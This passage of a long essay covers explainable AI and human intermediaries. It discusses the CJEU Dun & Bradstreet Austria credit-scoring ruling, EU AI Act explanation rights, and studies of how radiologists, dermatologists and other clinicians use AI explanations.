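Nguyen sees a serious problem with making experts publicly explain work that the public can't check directly. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who can't follow many of their actual reasons. The experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow, and this pressure distorts what they say and do. The argument develops a warning that the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave in 2002.

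O'Neill worried that experts would invent presentable reasons after acting on their real ones. Nguyen adds that they may avoid anything they can't defend in public, or come to adopt the public's measure of success as their own. Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities, for years judged them mainly by how little they spent on overheads. Donors could easily understand this measure, but charities responded by cutting staff and equipment until they worked less well. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would score worse on this measure because it would have fewer traffickers to convict.

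Something similar could happen to an expert who reviews credit models. Nguyen gives the example of a skilled paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill before she can say why. An experienced reviewer might suspect a problem in a bank's data before she can prove it. If she may report only what she can demonstrate to a lay reader, she may drop the suspicion instead of investigating it. If her employer counts how many refusals she explains in plain language, she may favour short explanations that misrepresent the model.

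The objection applies more strongly to public scoring of experts than to explaining a decision to the person affected. Nguyen's main examples are simple measures that outsiders imposed on whole organisations. Nguyen also accepts that transparency is easier to justify when mistakes would be very harmful, or when experts are supposed to help people pursue their own goals. Patients, for example, know less than doctors about treatments but more about what they want from their lives. A loan applicant is in a similar position, since she knows her plans and may know facts about her finances that the bank has missed.

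An expert could therefore give two accounts of her work. She would give other specialists her full technical reasons, including her hunches, which they could check, and give the applicant only the reasons that bear on the applicant's case. The public would still have to trust the specialists, and Nguyen observes that using expert regulators moves the problem "up a level". Regulators may be lenient towards companies that could later offer them well-paid jobs.

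In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that when governments use algorithms, counterfactual explanations and transparency both promise to empower people but create "problematic relationships of dependence" among AI experts, officials and the public. Certified intermediaries could deepen that dependence unless people outside the profession can check some of their results.

Nguyen borrows a partial solution from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people can't evaluate theoretical physics, but they can see that bridges stay up, which gives them reason to trust engineers, who rely on materials scientists, who in turn rely on physicists. To trust AI experts in this way, people must start from a result they can recognise as good without special training. The Swedish mammography trial offers one, because anyone can understand that screening found more cancers without more false alarms. People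 have no such obvious way to judge explanations of credit refusals, although a record of mistakes found and corrected would be a start.

### Treating the AI as the expert

Ross draws a different conclusion from Hardwig. People rely on weather forecasters and structural engineers whose reasoning they can't follow, and she thinks it may be equally reasonable to rely on some opaque AI. In her view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and other evidence of trustworthiness could take its place. Her proposal therefore needs institutions that can establish when a system deserves the kind of deference we give to experts, rather than an expert to explain the system.

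She adapts Hardwig's conditions into three tests for using opaque AI where people could be harmed:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the same scale.
2. Transparent models are not practically capable of performing it.
3. Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available.

Ross acknowledges that many existing uses of AI may fail these tests. Credit scoring probably does, because banks have long assessed loans with human staff and readable models. But the test of scale seems too strict. It would also exclude the software in the Swedish trial, since radiologists were already reading every mammogram.

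Her final guidelines are better. The criteria are whether the decision is ethically significant, whether a transparent process could perform the task equally well, and whether the benefits outweigh the downsides of failing at the task and of not attempting it. These guidelines could permit opaque software in breast screening while requiring a readable model at the bank.

Ross also wants to copy the institutions that support trust in human experts. Professional bodies license doctors and lawyers and can revoke those licences, and lay people can look for agreement among independent specialists. For AI, she suggests some form of certification, along with comparing answers from several models with different designs and training data. If the models agree, we have more reason to believe their answer.

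Hospitals everywhere may give extra care to asthmatic patients with pneumonia, so models trained on different hospitals' records could all associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Under Goldman's formula, their agreement would add little evidence, because they would be just as likely to agree if they were all wrong about what would happen without that care.

Human experts also have long track records, which new models lack. Ross suggests counting epochs, which are complete passes through the training data, as a substitute for years of experience, though she calls any such substitute highly speculative. Epochs are also a poor substitute because each one repeats the same records. A doctor's years of practice count as evidence because they test her judgement on new patients.

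The analogy is weakest on accountability. A lawyer who faces disbarment has a reason to be careful, and the people she failed can demand an explanation from her. Withdrawing a model's certificate would protect future applicants, but the model can't answer for what it did to earlier ones, so the people who built it or chose to use it would have to. Di Nucci also argues that even reliable advice from an opaque system may be of little use in policymaking, because opponents can easily contest advice that nobody can explain.

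### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning think medical professionals need to know why they should rely on a system at all. They call the answer an institutional explanation, which covers what the developers designed the system to do, whose data they used, how doctors took part in the design, how the system performed in real clinics, and when it will be retested. They argue that accuracy scores and technical explanations mean little to doctors without this background.

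Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why laboratory results aren't enough. It was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit images. In clinics, where many images were blurred or poorly lit, it was much less effective and sometimes couldn't read them at all. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

A system that works when a hospital adopts it may also stop working later. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm that nobody had independently tested, from the company Epic, to predict which patients would deteriorate. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, when every alternative was also uncertain. Eight months later, the virus, patients and treatments had all changed, and it was no longer reasonable to keep using the algorithm without an independent test.

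They apply the same idea to the pneumonia model and argue that a list of its most important inputs would not have helped. The list would have correctly put asthma near the top, but it would not have mentioned the extra care that asthmatic patients received. Doctors needed someone to tell them that the predictions assumed each patient would get the treatment that similar patients usually get.

That would have prevented the misunderstanding. But the institution can't warn doctors about an assumption it hasn't discovered, and explaining the model's behaviour is a good way to find such assumptions.

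An institutional explanation would help the bank's clerk more than the applicant. The clerk could learn from it that the developers tested the model on salaried borrowers and that he should be wary of its scores for the self-employed, but it wouldn't explain why the bank refused the applicant. The bank and its suppliers would also write the explanation themselves, so they might leave out an embarrassing test result. An expert intermediary could compare the explanation with the bank's records and then look into why the bank refused this applicant.

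### Five conditions for an intermediary

To do this for the refused applicant, an intermediary would have to meet five conditions:

1. Competence: she understands both this type of model and the type of decision, and her certifiers have tested her on both.
2. Access: she can see the applicant's data and the bank's test records, and she can run the model with different inputs.
3. Independence: neither her pay nor her next job depends on a favourable report.
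4. A duty to give reasons: she has to tell the applicant what she found, how she knows and what she could not establish.
5. A remedy: if she finds a mistake, someone with authority over the decision has to reconsider it.

González's proposal provides for experts' competence, although a general credential in AI isn't enough. It also gives experts a duty to teach the public, but that duty has to include giving reasons in individual cases as well as verdicts on whole systems. He says much less about access, independence and remedies, the conditions banks have the strongest incentive to resist.

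It is also difficult to meet all five at once. The people who know most about a bank's models often work for the bank or hope to. A bank that lets an outside expert in voluntarily can shut her out after a critical report, so she needs a legal right of access to stay independent. To avoid the distortion that Nguyen describes, an expert who has a duty to give reasons should still be allowed to report a suspicion, as long as she labels it as one.

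The intermediary usually does not control the remedy. Suppose an intermediary establishes that the bank counted a loan the applicant had already repaid, and that her debt payments take up 30% of her income instead of 45%. The applicant now has a usable explanation of the refusal and proof that it was based on a mistake. But if the bank does not have to act on the intermediary's report, she still has no loan and no new decision.

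## A refused phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know why. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An expert, a data protection authority and several courts worked on the case, so it is a good test of what different intermediaries can do for one person.

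### An explanation that didn't fit

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, but it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

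The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, it claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and exact data sources, among other things. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

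The 2019 decision was final, but CK still did not get an explanation. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the decision. CK then sued again, this time in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's explanation to CK was wrong. The explanation suggested that her credit was very good, which should have got her the contract, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

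### The expert's list

To enforce the 2019 decision, the Vienna court had to specify what the company must do. It thought that only an expert could work this out, so it appointed one. The expert concluded that the company had to give CK at least the following:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
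- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

An example with made-up numbers shows what each item is for. Suppose the company gives customers up to 100 points each for age, address and time at that address, and averages the three to get a score. CK gets 80 points for her age, 30 for her address and 70 for her time there, so her score is (80 + 30 + 70) / 3 = 60. The operator accepts customers who score 55 or more.

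She learns very little from being told that the three factors have "equal weighting". She can't tell from this how many points she received for each factor, or even which factor matters most. If customers' points for age range only from 70 to 80, age can change a score by at most 3.3 points. If their points for address range from 0 to 90, address can change it by up to 30 points, about nine times as much, even though the weights are equal.

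With the expert's list, CK could calculate that she should have scored 60 and been accepted. If the operator had received a score of 50 instead, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the company used an old address worth no points, since (80 + 0 + 70) / 3 = 50. She could use the intervals to check whether the company had put her in the right age band. The other customers' scores would help her check whether the company really used this formula. If the formula reproduced their scores but not hers, the company must have treated her differently or used different data about her.

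Most of this is a technical explanation, and a real formula could be much harder to follow than an average of three numbers. The first item is an exception, because CK would recognise an old address immediately.

### Whose decision it was

The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in 2022, but the CJEU suspended the case while it dealt with one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Credit agencies could argue that they only supply scores and that lenders make the decisions. A lender could then truthfully say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, which would leave the applicant with nobody to ask.

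In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in *SCHUFA* that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The agency then owes her an explanation, and unlike that company, it knows the formula.

How much this helps depends on what "draws strongly" means. If a bank clerk approves or refuses every loan according to the score, the agency has in effect made the decision, but if the clerk seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may fall outside Article 22. The applicant's right to an explanation is then less certain, because the GDPR guarantees information about the logic "at least" for decisions that Article 22 covers. A lender could therefore try to avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each decision,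 and a court would have to establish whether the employee exercised any judgement.

### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court replied that *SCHUFA* had not answered its questions, so CK's case resumed. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU began with the word "meaningful". Some translations of the GDPR call for useful information and others for relevant or important information, while the English and German terms can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be useful and relevant as well as easy to understand.

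The CJEU argued mainly that the information is meant to help people use their right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The court concluded that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used.

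A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not be a sufficient explanation for CK, though it might be very useful to someone checking the explanation.

The company also can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. This is stricter than the 2019 EU guidelines, which accepted that explaining an output is not always possible. But the ruling probably doesn't force companies to use readable models, because the CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would show CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company can produce one even for an opaque model.

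On the most natural reading of "actually applied", a bank could not explain a refusal with a simplified rule that it doesn't use. A counterfactual also has to come from the real assessment. In the example, CK's disclosed score of 60 is already above the cutoff of 55, so the company can't use it to tell her what would have to change for her to pass. It has to start from the score of 50 that led to the refusal.

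The CJEU addressed this contradiction by ruling that CK's right of access to her own data would cover the profile the company produced for the phone operator, if the company had not already given it to her. If that profile differed from the result she had received, the company also had to explain the difference.

The judgment helps CK less in checking whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it herself. The CJEU confirmed that she may check her personal data, and a company that describes a procedure it did not use would be breaking the law. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it quoted official guidance that companies don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Without the formula or the comparison scores, CK might notice a contradiction as obvious as the one in her case, but she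 would probably miss a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal.

### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula could easily qualify, since a rival that learned it could use it without paying to develop its own.

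Austrian law went further and, as a rule, excluded the right of access wherever access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't settle the conflict in advance. Someone has to weigh the two interests in each case, and protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

The company may not do this weighing itself. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may learn. Checking the comparison scores on the expert's list against the formula could require data about the other customers. An authority or court could have someone do the calculation and tell CK the result without telling her anything about those customers.

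This seems a good compromise, partly because a usable explanation can often be given without revealing the secret. The company could tell CK that she would have passed with her current address, while keeping private how many points any address is worth.

But if only the judge sees the disputed material, CK can't point out a mistake in it. The Vienna court asked what rights she would have in that situation. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU rules require judges who restrict access to documents to let at least one person from each side, and that side's lawyers, see them. The CJEU did not give CK an equivalent guarantee. It left the authority or court to decide between full and partial disclosure according to what she needs to exercise her rights. She might therefore have to accept an official's word that the formula is sound, much as Hardwig's layman accepts an expert's.

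The Mondaq commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and notes that the duty will add to the authorities' workload.

### What each intermediary could give her

The appointed expert was probably best placed to check whether the company's account was true. Given the formula and the data, the expert could recalculate CK's score, compare it with the one the operator received, and see how changing her details affected it. But the Vienna court had asked what the company must disclose, not how to explain the refusal to CK. The resulting list contains what a specialist would need to run these checks, and most customers would need help to use it.

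Unlike an adviser on the company's payroll, a court-appointed expert doesn't depend on the company for work, but does depend on the court to grant access and set the question. A judge who wanted to help CK could ask whether the formula produces the score that led to the refusal, and what realistic difference in her data would have changed it. The expert could answer in two sentences without disclosing the formula.

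Under the GDPR, the data protection authority can demand from a company any information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep confidential information secret even after they leave. CK could also complain to the authority without first suing anyone. In the example, the authority could find the old address in the company's records and tell her. This would give her a usable explanation and grounds for a correction, and the company would keep its secret.

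The authority was the first body to side with CK, but the company delayed matters by going to court. An authority also needs people who understand scoring models. It can use its legal powers to obtain a formula, but its lawyers may not notice that the formula doesn't produce the score in the file. The CJEU requires companies to hand over their secrets but sets no standard for the competence of the people who receive them.

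A court can settle disputes about secrecy and appoint an expert when it lacks the knowledge. Its decisions are binding, unlike an expert's report. But the 2019 decision had little effect, because the city accepted that the company had complied. The city could have seen from the file, without expert help, that the company had added nothing. At that stage, CK needed someone willing to enforce the decision she had already won.

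Courts are also slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision and the CJEU's judgment, and the contract would have cost CK €120 a year. Few people would go to court over a refusal like this, even with a strong case. The judgment will probably help later customers more than CK, because they can cite it in a complaint.

The three intermediaries would work best together. The authority or court would obtain the records, the expert would test them, and one of the three would tell CK in plain language what had happened and what remained uncertain. The judgment allows this but doesn't require it. It places the duty to explain on the company, so CK could get a ruling that the company's explanation is adequate and still have nobody to answer her questions about it.

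None of the three was deciding whether the operator should accept CK. The CJEU only interprets the law, and left the Vienna court to decide what the company still had to provide. A complete victory there would have given her an explanation and better grounds for contesting the refusal, but not the phone contract itself.

### A second right, under the AI Act

The GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not the system behind them counts as AI. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds another right for people affected by certain AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Digital Omnibus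 on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, mentions assessing creditworthiness as one of the high-risk uses.

The two rights differ in several ways:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Which decisions** | Those made solely by automated means | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system |
| **Who must explain** | The company that controls the data processing, such as the credit agency | The organisation that uses the AI system to decide, such as a bank |
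| **What it must explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 could help most when a person makes the final decision. If a clerk takes a model's score seriously but also considers other evidence, the decision might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the bank would still be basing it on the model's output. The applicant could then ask what part the score played and what else counted against her.

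But Article 86 may entitle her to less detail. A bank could say that it used a credit score, that hers was too low and that the clerk found no reason to make an exception. That explanation arguably covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she still wouldn't know why her score was low. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would look to the GDPR first.

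### When Article 86 starts to apply

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI is now law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses such as credit assessment, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

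The regulation did not amend or postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies to credit models because the Act lists them. The bank could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

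A less noticed provision, which may matter for longer, exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption also covers the duty to explain. A bank that started using a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigned it might then owe its applicants no explanation under Article 86. Banks retrain their models on new data from time to time, and it is unclear whether this counts as a significant design change. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and users must comply by August 2030.

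The regulation also relaxed the rules on staff training. Organisations that use AI previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, and the European Parliament and Council added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The bank's clerk may therefore have to explain the model's role to an applicant without understanding the model much better than the applicant does.

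Another change lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documents about an AI system from the authority that supervises it, if they need them for their work. The authority must get the documents from the company where necessary. In a case like the Finnish loan refusal, an equality body could use this power to check for the applicant whether the decision relied on forbidden grounds. But in the summer of 2026 several countries had not yet appointed their supervising authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

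### Data protection rules under negotiation

The Digital Omnibus would also amend the GDPR, but these amendments are not yet law. The Commission's original proposal would have restructured Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a draft by the member states that appeared to drop this change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a revised draft whose preamble restates people's right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing.

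The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should have its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides will negotiate a final text. Changes to Article 22 could return in those talks. Until a new law takes effect, companies must follow Articles 15 and 22 as the CJEU interpreted them in CK's case.

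## Doctors between diagnostic AI and patients

CK had a right to an explanation, but nobody had the job of giving her one. Patients are better placed because when a scan looks abnormal, a licensed doctor interprets it, tells them what it probably means and discusses what to do next. If the hospital uses AI to read scans, the same doctor can act as an intermediary between the software and the patient. Unlike an adviser on credit refusals, the doctor can also overrule the software and change the diagnosis herself.

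A doctor who stands between diagnostic AI and a patient has to judge whether the software is right about that patient and explain its output to them. She can be good at one task and bad at the other. A radiologist might spot a wrong diagnosis at once but struggle to describe the software to a frightened patient. Another doctor might explain a diagnosis in plain language without noticing that it is wrong.

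### Radiologists and a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of explanation helps doctors judge AI output. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words, producing 2,020 assessments.

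The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
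|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4's own accuracy** | 75% | 65% (top of the list) | 80% |
| **Radiologists' gain over working without AI** | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| **Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong** | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

In the last row, the lower figure in each range is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct even though its diagnosis was wrong. That never happened with step-by-step reasoning.

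Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Radiologists also did 7.2 points better with step-by-step reasoning than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow or overrule GPT-4.

But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That extra case could raise the score of a doctor who follows the advice by up to five percentage points, which could be most of the 7.2. To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues separately analyzed the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The reasoning no longer had a significant effect on those cases. Radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6%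 without AI.

This doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. The restricted analysis excluded the cases in which the formats differed, where AI support made the most difference. Another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

The rates in the last row of the table are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning exposes mistakes. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time when its reasoning was faulty and 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound. They seem to have judged the diagnosis mostly apart from the reasoning. These rates come from only a few cases, and GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so small differences between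 them mean little.

Doctors given the list of five did much worse, which is surprising because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. The three groups found their AI support about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have discovered the problem by asking its radiologists how helpful the support was.

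GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups. The radiologists lost accuracy when they rejected correct diagnoses, and rejecting a wrong one helped only if they then found the right one. A doctor who checks good software's diagnoses therefore doesn't automatically improve on them, although in a clinic she would know much more about the patient than a short description provides.

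### Dermatologists and neurosurgeons

Explanations may be more useful when they use the doctor's own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained software on images in which dermatologists had marked the features they use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The software could then name such a feature and highlight it in the image.

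In one study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of which showed melanomas. They saw only the software's diagnosis in the first round, and the diagnosis with an explanation in the second. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

The improvement of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Some of it may have come from seeing the images a second time, because everyone saw the version without explanations first. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, since studies of radiologists suggest that doctors rarely remember individual images. A previous study by the same team found no significant improvement. The software in that study displayed all of its explanations, including doubtful ones, whereas the newer software displayed only the one with the highest confidence.

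Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested heatmaps, the usual form of attribution for images. They asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to judge whether the brain tumour in each of 25 MRI scans was a glioblastoma, the highest grade of its type, or a lower grade. The doctors first judged each scan alone, then saw the software's answer and could change theirs, and finally saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the software. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the software's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap as well, though the last increase could easily be due to chance.

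The doctors improved mainly by agreeing more often with software that was better at the task than they were. After seeing the software's answer, they changed 44 of 759 judgements, always to agree with it, and 36 of those changes were right. After seeing the heatmaps, they changed only 13, and nine of those changes were right. On average, they did not significantly outperform the software, which was right about 88% of the scans by itself.

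Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons. A bright patch over a tumour shows a neurosurgeon where the software found evidence, but not what that evidence was. The dermatologists had a named feature to look for, which may be why explanations helped them slightly more.

This study also shows why counts of positive results should be read with care. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as finding that explanations improved clinicians' decisions. One of their examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came before the neurosurgeons had seen any heatmaps.

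The format of an explanation may matter less than whether the AI is right. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but the doctors scored higher when the AI made fewer mistakes (97.5% instead of 95.5%). Scores were so high that no format could have improved them much. The doctors preferred highlighted text and trusted it most.

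### Biased models and faulty explanations

Doctors most need a good explanation when the software is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Asked why patients were struggling to breathe, participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap.

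The researchers also showed participants models that had been trained to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density in an X-ray indicates a patient's age. Biased models lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

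These models are now several years old, but the result is still a reason for concern about the people who used them. The example of the asthmatic pneumonia patients suggested that a doctor would immediately reject an absurd reason. Yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, a strong hint that something was wrong. One difference is that a doctor can disagree directly with the statement "asthma lowers the risk of death", whereas she has to work out what a heatmap implies before she can disagree with it.

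Faulty explanations can also undo the benefit of good advice. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), four junior and four more senior doctors chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those chosen by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the software's dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement was not significant, but the doctors' confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

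For ten cases, the researchers then secretly scrambled the explanations, matching each fact about the patient with the wrong influence on the dose. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. The test was very small, and its measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how many doses got worse. But it suggests that junior doctors, who gained the most from good explanations, are also the most vulnerable to bad ones.

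The good explanations in this study are problematic because He and colleagues added constraints to bring the method's results into line when they conflicted with medical knowledge. The method was a relative of the Shapley value that also measures how inputs interact. In one case, a patient's insulin had been halved the day before and his blood sugar had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained version, it had raised the dose.

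He and colleagues constrained the explanations but didn't change the model that chose the doses. The original explanation may have misdescribed the model, and the constraint corrected it. But if the model had learned something senseless, the constraint hid this from the doctor. Specialists judged 74.3% of the final explanation items fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were comparing the items with medical knowledge, which can't show whether the model works that way. If a hospital had constrained the pneumonia model's explanations in the same way, its doctors might have read a sensible explanation about asthma while the model went on rating asthmatic patients as low-risk.

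Few researchers have tested this kind of danger. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six explicitly measured whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of the six, did harm in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen for being wrong. Both designs that helped deliberately made agreement harder, one by adding friction to the decision and the other by presenting contrasting explanations.

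### Comparing the software with one's own judgement

A Norwegian hospital helped clinicians question software without explaining how the software worked. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of the hospital's developers and three clinicians. The developers had trained a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the child moving. Clinicians with special training can often see warning signs, but they struggle to say what they are looking for and usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is at least a year old.

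The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations, but the clinicians couldn't say which kind when asked. So the team showed them predictions for real infants, always after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, and waited for questions. A clinician named Hanne had been slightly worried about the second infant, but the model estimated the risk at 1%. She asked whether she could see the model's input.

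The team had also watched one clinician settle a disagreement about another child by replaying a ten-second clip until her colleagues saw what she had seen. The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of the video. For the third infant, the predicted risk rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which usually means nothing without other signs.

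The clearest test was the eighth infant, whom the clinicians had judged to be at low risk before the model estimated the risk at 76%. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said Hanne. She watched the video again and assessed the child's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

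A doctor should respond this way to a colleague who disagrees with her, whereas the neurosurgeons tended to switch to the software's answer. But the study had only nine infants and one serious disagreement, and it measured whether clinicians trusted the model, not whether their diagnoses improved. The graph also doesn't show the reasons for the model's output. The clinicians noticed a clenched fist in the clip, but the model may have reacted to something else.

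It probably also helped that the clinicians had formed their own view before they saw the model's output. But this order may make the software less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a view, but made little difference afterwards. A hospital may therefore have to choose between doctors who make more use of the software and doctors who can check it independently.

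### Four questions a patient might ask

A patient who learns that software helped to diagnose her could want to know several different things. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* found that 29 of the 33 papers it reviewed discussed transparency, explainability or related ideas, usually without distinguishing them clearly. Medical ethicists have proposed four levels of explicability that separate the questions. The second level, confusingly, uses "intelligibility" in a narrower sense than the general principle does. Here is how they might apply to a patient with a suspicious mole:

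| Level | The patient's question | What her dermatologist might tell her |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Did you use AI? | Software assessed a photograph of the mole. |
| **Intelligibility** | How does AI like this work in general? | It learned from many photographs of moles with known diagnoses, and it makes mistakes. |
| **Interpretability** | How does this particular system work? | Whose skin was in the photographs, how often the software is right, and that the dermatologist makes the final diagnosis. |
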